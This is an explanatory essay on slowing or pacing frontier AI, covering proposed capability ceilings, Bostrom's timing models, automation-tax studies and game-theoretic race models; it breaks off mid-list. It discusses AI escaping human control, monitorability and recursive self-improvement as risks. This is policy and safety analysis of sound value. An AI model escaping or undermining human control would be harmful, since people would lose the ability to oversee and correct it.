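# Can AGI be slowed so that people keep up? Competition, convenience and the evidence

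## What it would mean to slow AI so that people can keep up

People who want to slow artificial intelligence (AI) want developers to hold back the growth of the most capable systems for a time so that something slower can catch up. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which people themselves are among the things that must catch up. It called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow".

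Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all mental work about as well as people, so that one system could stand in for a bookkeeper, a translator and a research chemist. Definitions of AGI vary, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), reserves the term for systems that match or exceed top human performance at acting independently, working across many fields and doing mental tasks well, all at once.

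OpenAI's reason for a limit is that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, might escape control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Under a second principle, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) printed in full, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that alignment and "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) will limit progress for now. Soon afterwards, he wrote, society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

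The proposal would in effect cap AI capabilities at the level people have reached, plus a margin that widens as safety methods are shown to work. If people's capabilities don't grow, the cap can rise only through the margin. OpenAI suggests a possible measure for the models (perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text) but none for people, and it does not say how people's capabilities would grow.

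### Who would have to keep up

Calls for a slowdown often don't distinguish between three things that might keep up with AI: safety research and oversight; laws, institutions and the economy; and people's own abilities. Different people would have to do the work in each case.

Extra time would most clearly help safety research. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense when campaigners first proposed it in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Researchers and engineers at the companies, outside evaluators and some academics would do this work, and they probably number in the thousands.

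AI can do part of this work too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic described giving a team of AI agents the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model performs better when trained on correct answers than the weak supervisor does on its own, and the score was the share of that gap a solution closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help in this way, but wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on alignment and monitoring will probably be too slow to permit all the acceleration that AI could bring to pretraining, the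 stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. If so, AI's help cannot fully replace extra time.

Institutions are even slower. Anthropic, quoted in Scientific American, wants the world to have the option of a slowdown "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* also puts "societal resilience" beside safety and alignment. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a full day to say hello. In computer security, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and Anthropic says the bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Software maintainers, legislators, regulators, judges and employers have to catch up mostly as part of their jobs, while the rest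 of the public has to vote, comply with new rules and sometimes retrain.

Nobody can build another person's abilities by studying or practicing for them. The effect of limiting AI relative to human ability also depends on what counts as ability. If a person working with AI tools counts as more capable, human capability rises whenever AI improves, and the limit would loosen with the progress it was meant to restrain. If only unaided ability counts, people would have to learn more and think better, or undergo human enhancement, which means raising mental abilities by genetic, medical or brain-implant methods.

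The objection that people prefer ease is therefore strongest against plans that rely on the public becoming more capable. An idle public might slow institutions somewhat, if voters lose interest or workers put off retraining, but it would not stop a few thousand specialists from doing alignment research, which they have chosen as a career. The objection still applies partly to specialists, since they too hand mental work to tools, a habit psychologists call cognitive offloading. One Anthropic employee told the company they had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

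### What slowing down can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier company builds such models. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Because the frontier moves, a rule about it applies to a handful of companies and not to most users and makers of AI.

"Slowing" AI can mean several things. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) includes a general loss of speed (for example, if funding ran out), a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Two narrower terms have since dominated the debate.

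A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models, such as OpenAI's suspension of work on its most capable models in September 2026. Pausing release is different from pausing training. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects outsiders from misuse, but the developer can still use it in-house to build the next one.

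Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. In Amodei's account, training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In an early example, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The term came into wider use in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The blogger thezvi stressed that they were asking for the means to slow AI, and not yet for a slowdown.

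A slowdown is unilateral if one company or country carries it out alone and coordinated if rivals carry it out together. Anthropic's view, which Dawn quoted, is that one company could pause at once but would accomplish much less, because the pause "would change who the front-runner is". For a coordinated pause, Lawfare described a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
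2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds fixed beforehand.

The distinction also matters legally, because US antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement, but a joint commitment could be challenged, depending on how firmly it binds the parties.

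Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. It comes in degrees. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still chose most of the goals, and in June Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided. By September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible if "full" recursive self-improvement means, as it does for Pachocki, a process that runs entirely without human oversight. The partial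 form is enough to explain the urgency, because a delay that would have given people ample time at the old speed is less useful at the new one.

### The two doubts as arguments

The doubt about competition is the more familiar of the two. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A company or country that slows while its rivals do not loses ground to them.
2. No company or country will accept that loss.
3. Rivals cannot bind one another to slow together.
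4. So nobody slows.

People who voice this doubt often leave out the third premise, but without it the argument rules out only unilateral slowdowns. *Pacing the Frontier* accepts something close to the first two premises, saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", but it draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should make the third premise false.

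Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Whether AI has this structure is a question of fact. Grace pointed out that people everywhere avoid eating sand without any treaty, because hardly anyone gains by eating it. If a developer believed that an unsafe superintelligence would ruin its maker along with everybody else, racing would not be the better choice, and restraint would depend more on shared knowledge of the danger than on enforcement.

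All three premises are empirical. The first depends on catch-up time, or how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level. A company with a year's lead can stop for three months and stay ahead, but one with a three-week lead cannot. Evidence on the second comes from what companies and governments have done when caution put them at a disadvantage. Read strictly, this premise is already false, since OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". How large a loss a developer will accept, and for how long, is still unknown. Evidence on the third comes from the history of earlier technologies, present dealings between governments, and whether inspectors could detect cheating. Researchers can use formal models to work out which combinations of these facts make restraint stable, but they need other evidence to establish the facts.

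The doubt about ease has a different shape:

1. When the rewards are equal, people tend to choose the less demanding of two options.
2. Becoming more capable takes long effort, and each person has to make it.
3. A slowdown would give people time but would leave the rewards for that effort much as they are.
4. So most people would not become more capable in the time gained.

Psychologists call the tendency in the first premise effort avoidance, and laboratory experiments can test it by offering people an easy and a hard task for the same pay. Outside the laboratory, rewards are seldom equal, and people do learn languages and train as surgeons, so even a clear experimental result would leave the argument depending mostly on the third premise. Evidence on that premise comes from field studies of what people have done with shorter working hours, unexpected money or free courses. Testing the second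 premise requires studies of learning with and without AI help, as well as evidence on enhancement, because an implant or a drug that worked might raise ability with little daily effort. Surveys are less useful here because they record stated preferences (what people say they want), while the argument concerns revealed preferences (what their choices suggest they want).

To conclude from this that a slowdown is pointless, one must also assume that extra time is worth having only if people use it to improve themselves, and no experiment can settle whether that is true. Someone who would be content with five more years of ordinary life while specialists worked on safety can accept the whole argument and still favor delay. Under a ceiling of the kind OpenAI proposes, however, the two doubts are connected. If human ability stayed flat, the limit could rise only through better safety methods,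 and the longer it stayed in place, the more time rivals would have to break it.

### The main positions

People who want to develop AI fast think that cures, growth or a lead over rival states are worth more than the safety that delay might bring. Amodei is not one of them, but he illustrates their argument with the death of his father, from a disease that became curable a few years later.

A second group would race to build the most capable AI that people can still control, then pause briefly and use the lead for alignment research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that this is the company's plan, and objects that the lead would probably last less than a month.

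Anthropic's declared position is that AI development should be paced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks instead for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Others would delay for a decade or more, and one plan would put off superintelligence until 2040. A delay that long would give institutions time to change, but rivals would have to hold back for far longer than any company has yet done alone.

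The most demanding position is to halt development until enhancement has made people more capable. Aguirre also wants to keep AGI unbuilt, and would wait until scientific understanding and governance are ready for it. Scientists and governments would have to do a lot to meet that condition, but the public would not have to become cleverer.

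## Models of how long a delay is worth

Delaying advanced AI, whether by three months or until 2040, means people go without some of what it could do for them in return for a better chance of surviving its arrival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate how long it is worth waiting, given this trade-off. He concluded that even large risks are often worth taking fairly soon, which shocked some readers because he is a philosopher known for warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

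Bostrom's calculation takes into account that people would also die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people intended could speed up medicine enormously, perhaps enough to undo aging. He therefore likens building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient may die on the table, but refusing the operation only means dying later, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first. He counts the expected years of life of people alive today and leaves out future generations.

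### Launch now or never

Suppose first that the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

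Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. If life afterward is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%.

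The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It also falls, to roughly 44%, if people value each year of life 3% less for every year they must wait for it, because 1,400 years are then worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary remaining life about 18. Replying to comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this first model. He meant the model to answer people who claim that even a modest AI risk must shorten the average life.

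### When to launch

Nobody has to choose between today and never. A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows what waiting does. Suppose that everyone wants only to maximize the chance of living to see a successful launch, that 2.5% of people die each year (which gives the average of 40 years), and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If p is the risk of a launch today, the chance after a wait of t years is

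0.975ᵗ × (1 − p × 0.9ᵗ).

| Wait | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 1 year | 80% | 54% |
| 5 years | 78% | 62% |
| 9 years | 73% | 64% |
| 20 years | 59% | 57% |

If the starting risk is 20%, waiting a year raises the chance that the launch succeeds from 80% to 82%, but 2.5% of people die before it happens. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is then 79.95%, almost the same as without the wait. If the starting risk is 50%, the first year raises the chance of success to 55%, which far outweighs the deaths. The yearly gain then shrinks as the risk falls. The best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. In general, people in this example should wait as long as the risk is above about 20%.

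Bostrom's own basic model also counts the years that people live while they wait, and this makes the best waits slightly longer.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

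Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done and a long wait is unnecessary.

Changing the assumptions changes these numbers, but the pattern holds if safety improves by at least 10% a year. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, the best waits are 2.6 years from a starting risk of 20% and 11.3 years from 50%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the waits fall to zero and 6.7 years. Most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or take them all away, and when Bostrom adds this kind of caution, the waits are 1.1 and 8.4 years. But if safety improves by only 1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from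 zero to 29 years at a starting risk of 50%.

Even in the cautious version of the model, if researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, people who wait for the best moment to launch still face an 18 to 21% risk that everyone dies. Researchers would have to halve the risk every year to lower it to about 4%.

### Speed first, then a short pause

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers must study weaker predecessors, but afterward they can examine the real system and use it as an assistant. In a fuller model, Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months) after AGI becomes available, 25% for the following year, 5 or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year from then on. At these rates, the risk falls by about 30% in the first 0.3 years and by nearly half in the first 1.3 years.

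If AGI is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it is 3.6 months when today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years when it is 50%, and 3 years when it is 80%. If developers could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best course at 20% risk would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At 80% risk, they would gain nothing by reaching AGI sooner.

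The length of these pauses depends heavily on where Bostrom put the boundaries between phases. The first phase ends after 3.6 months and the second after 1.3 years, and more than half of the pauses in his main table for this model are one of those two lengths. His rates are illustrative rather than estimated from data. Anthropic's experiment with AI agents as safety researchers gives some support to the idea of a burst of progress once capable systems exist. But if progress were slower at first and steadier later, the best pause could be much longer.

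Bostrom also adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment, so one with an 80% risk usually fails and one with a 10% risk usually passes. Developers then no longer need a fixed launch date, because they can launch after good results and wait after bad ones. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. When AGI is five years off, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. In a case where AGI is available at once, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

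He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and says that the result does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, if chips and algorithms keep improving while training is stopped, capabilities may jump when the pause ends. A pause meant to be brief may also become permanent.

The advice gives a formal basis to the plan of racing ahead and then spending the lead on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a rival catches up. But he put the leader's lead in early 2026 at a few months, and the critic CA23 expects less than one month. A lead of a few months might cover a 3.6-month pause but not one of 1.3 years, so a pause longer than the lead needs rivals to hold back as well.

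### How many people die during a delay

The death rate in these models is too high for short waits. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's eight billion. Bostrom's 2.5% gives the right average for remaining life, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, and most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With 0.8% in the simplified example, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7%. The best wait becomes about ten years from a starting risk of 20% and about nineteen from 50%. The actual best waits would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would age in the meantime and its death rate would rise.

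The same numbers allow a rough check without a model. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in that year. For people now alive, a year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

A delay until 2040 would last about thirteen years, during which somewhat more than 10% of today's population would die. Someone who puts the present risk at 5% therefore cannot justify the delay by the interests of existing people, even if it removed the risk completely. With an estimate of 30%, they could justify it on those grounds if it lowered the risk to about 20% or less.

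Old and young people have conflicting interests that these averages don't show. By the rule in the simplified example, a person with a 10% chance of dying within the year should want to launch as soon as the risk is below about 53%, while a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait until it is under 1%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, shortens the best wait, because people who are sick, old or poor have less to lose and less time.

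### What else could improve

In the basic models, only safety improves with time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, reject that assumption. Their *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. They argue that gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, and that narrow AI built for biology can help. People who die too early could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. They add that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill the sick people it was supposed to save.

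Better medicine would justify a longer wait. If the yearly death rate in the simplified example fell from 2.5% to 1.25%, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk was down to about 11%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would rise from nine years to about fifteen. Bostrom ran a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to 0.07% as soon as AGI is available. With AGI available today and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

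Bostrom did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that he had in effect treated it as impossible in the main tables. Bostrom replied that progress against aging had been slow so far and that expensive treatments would be hard to distribute worldwide. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods of brain preservation work, yet hardly anyone signs up. These are good reasons not to expect death rates to halve within a few years, but they are weaker against plans that run for decades.

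The model has no separate term for other kinds of catching up. Stronger institutions would count only if they made the risk fall faster, and the same is true of cleverer researchers, on whom some of the longest plans rely. If people in general became wiser or more capable but this did nothing for safety, it would strengthen the case for waiting only by improving the quality of life before the launch.

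### People who do not exist yet

Philosophers call a standard "person-affecting" if it considers only existing people and "impersonal" if it includes everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) took the impersonal view. As he now summarizes it, even very long delays can be right on that view if they lower the risk of extinction. If civilization could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would shorten its future by one part in a hundred million. One percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected future by a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years.

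Waiting is still risky on this view, because some other catastrophe might end civilization first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that danger against the risk of launching and was surprised at how easily launch risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The simplified example also covers this case if the yearly chance of another such catastrophe replaces the death rate. With an illustrative chance of 0.1%, the best wait is about 29 years if the starting risk is 20% and about 38 years if it is 50%.

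Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, and even a little concern can justify a much longer delay. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The people making this sacrifice would still have a life expectancy of 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

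If most of the value of the future depends on superintelligence, a permanent ban would be nearly as bad as extinction on the impersonal view. A ten-year pause that cut the extinction risk by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent would then do more harm than good in expectation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks counting years of life is a mistake. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that people have preferences about more than their own well-being, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint, that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

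In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he regards the person-affecting view as only one element of a more plausible position. On that reading, someone who accepts his other assumptions and also cares about future generations should want to wait at least as long as his tables indicate, unless the pause is likely to become permanent.

### Slowing technology so that workers can adjust

Bostrom's models include deaths but not lost jobs. Some economists have studied whether a government should slow a technology that will make people richer in the long run, to give the workers it displaces time to move to other jobs.

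In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model the economy as a set of islands, each representing a kind of job. A new machine can do the work of some islands, and as it gets cheaper each year, wages on those islands fall. Workers can move to islands where wages are rising, but only a few manage it each year because finding a new job or learning a new skill takes time. Using data on routine jobs in the United States after 1985, they estimate that 2.7% of affected workers move each year, a rate at which half would take about 26 years to leave. They also estimate that affected workers' incomes fell by 12% by 2000 and recovered only by 2025.

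In their model, the government does best by taxing automation technology at 7.5 to 10% for the first decade and then phasing the tax out. This would have spared workers in the affected jobs a loss equivalent to 1 to 3% of their welfare, and might have left them up to 1% better off.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, found a reason for slowing automation that applies even if a government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers can expect their earnings to recover, but banks will not lend them much against future wages. Money is therefore worth most to them early on, which is when automation pushes their pay down. Firms ignore this when deciding how fast to automate, so they automate too fast.

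In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the US economy, the best policy is a tax on automation that lengthens its half-life (the time it takes to get halfway) from 16 to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to nearly zero by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. To help displaced workers as much through wage supplements, the government would have to give each of them about $20,000. An earlier draft of the paper put the overall gain at 4%, so the estimate is sensitive to how the model is built.

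Both studies support temporarily slowing the use of technology, but neither gives a reason to slow research. Lehr and Restrepo tested this directly and found no gain from slower technical progress, even when the government levies no tax. A small tax reduces output only slightly and raises revenue to share out, while slower progress makes the economy less productive and raises no revenue. A pause in training frontier models would therefore have to be justified by safety, since a tax on deployment would do more for displaced workers.

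Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which began cutting its tariffs in 1990 and reduced them by 37.5% in two years. They calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The fast cut would have been the best policy if 20% of workers in the affected industries had been able to move each year, but only about 3% could.

These models may fit AI less well. Routine workers in the 1980s could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, but AGI could by definition do nearly all mental work. If few jobs are left that it can't do, extra time would postpone the loss of income but not prevent it.

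Speed may also do lasting harm. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which retraining programs have a limited number of places. When AI displaces the same number of workers in a shorter time, the programs run out of places, and discouraged workers leave the labor force permanently. Two economies that end up equally automated can therefore differ in how many workers have permanently left. This result is theoretical, but if it is right, the older estimates are too low for a fast transition.

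### If adoption is slow anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, think the transition will be gradual even if society doesn't try to slow it. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines, they predict that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

The argument rests on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to use into four stages. The first is the invention itself, here language models. The second is a product built on it, such as a code editor with AI inside. The third is early adoption, for instance when individuals use AI to create simple apps, and the fourth is adaptation, when people change their habits to suit the technology. There is a big gap between models and products, and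 tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it will be useful. Each stage has its own pace, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not make employers, hospitals or courts change faster.

If they are right, displaced workers have more time than headlines about new models suggest. But even slow adoption may be too fast. The automation that Beraja and Zorzi studied took 16 years to get halfway without the government slowing it, and they found that workers would be better off if it took 22 years.

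Slow adoption also makes quick cures less likely. Bostrom expects near-AGI systems to have little early effect on death rates, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach billions of people. But his models assume that death rates drop on the day superintelligence is launched. If cures came ten years after launch, fewer people would live to benefit. In the simplified example, that delay would not change the best launch date, because it lowers the payoff by the same proportion whenever the launch takes place.

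The argument is less reassuring about safety. According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so their account hardly covers the danger considered in Bostrom's models. AI companies can also use their own models before the rest of the economy does, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. People working on AI safety may have only months to adapt, even if schools and employers have decades.

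## Models of whether rivals can hold back together

Bostrom calculates the best launch date as if somebody could choose it for everyone, but several companies and at least two governments each choose for themselves, and one that waits may see a rival launch first. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when rivals would wait together.

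### From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt

Most of these models start from the prisoner's dilemma. To represent the views of people who favor racing, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's better ("dominant") choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

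Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe that hurts both sides. Let its probability be 10% if one side races and 20% if both do, and let it cost each side L points. A lone racer then gets 4 − 0.1L, which is less than 3 once L is above 10. With L at 15, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

A now does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. If L is above 20, holding back is best even if the rival races.

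In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on trust, and the two sides need less of it when the shared danger is worse. With L at 11, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 90% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 50% with L at 15 and to 10% with L at 19.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they face the same expected loss whether or not they race. In the example above, this is true for A if B is racing and a second racer adds no danger. A then faces a 10% risk either way and gains 2 points by racing. But if B holds back, there is a risk only if A races, so A should hold back as long as L is above 10. The argument explains why a race is hard to leave once it has started, but does not show that rivals could never agree to stay out of one.

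Models of this kind for AI go back to "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and competition pushes teams to give up more, especially if they know a lot about one another's progress. The model assumes that the harm from a catastrophe is never greater than the benefit of winning, which leaves out the case that worries people most.

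### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues removed that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. The variable σ measures uncertainty about the outcome. When σ is small, the more capable state almost surely wins.

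For two equally capable states and a racing risk of r, their formulas reduce to two conditions. A mutual pause is stable if

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) / 2r − 1,

and mutual racing stops being stable if

C > W × (1 − r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) / 2r − 1.

With r at 15%, this gives:

| | Mutual pause is stable from C = | Mutual racing is unstable above C = |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
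| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Even in the least favorable case, a moratorium can be stable if the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each is better off holding back only if it can trust the other to do the same. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds because there is less to gain from racing. Uncertainty also lowers them because a burst of speed is less likely to decide the result.

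If one state is well ahead, its rival is harder to persuade to pause. With W still at 1 and σ at 0.1, a leader with an 88% chance of winning an even race will pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4. The laggard, however, will race against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

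Two features of the model make a moratorium look easier than it may be. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, at no risk. The "pause" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a halt, and the model assumes that care solves the safety problem. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their equations, so σ actually measures how much luck decides the race.

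The size of the winner's advantage, W, is also disputed. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that the race has no finish line and that each country will copy what the other discovers. He made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth would therefore set W low, while one that sees it as a weapon might set it near 1.

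### Two companies that watch each other

Companies can speed up or slow down at any time, after seeing what a competitor has done. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one.

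In the model, two firms care only about profit, and no government makes them slow down. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below a capability threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the more capable firm moves further past the threshold.

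Suppose that safety research moves at half the top speed, that racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year, and that a rival's racing lowers them by 15%. These numbers are only illustrative. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each one's profits grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster (half of 20 minus 15). If the rival races in any case, a firm that also races instead of keeping to the threshold gains 10 points a year (half of 20). Assuming that the risk above the threshold is constant, the result depends on how it compares with these two numbers:

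- Below 2.5% a year, the firms race, and permanent joint pacing is not stable.
- From 2.5% to 10%, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
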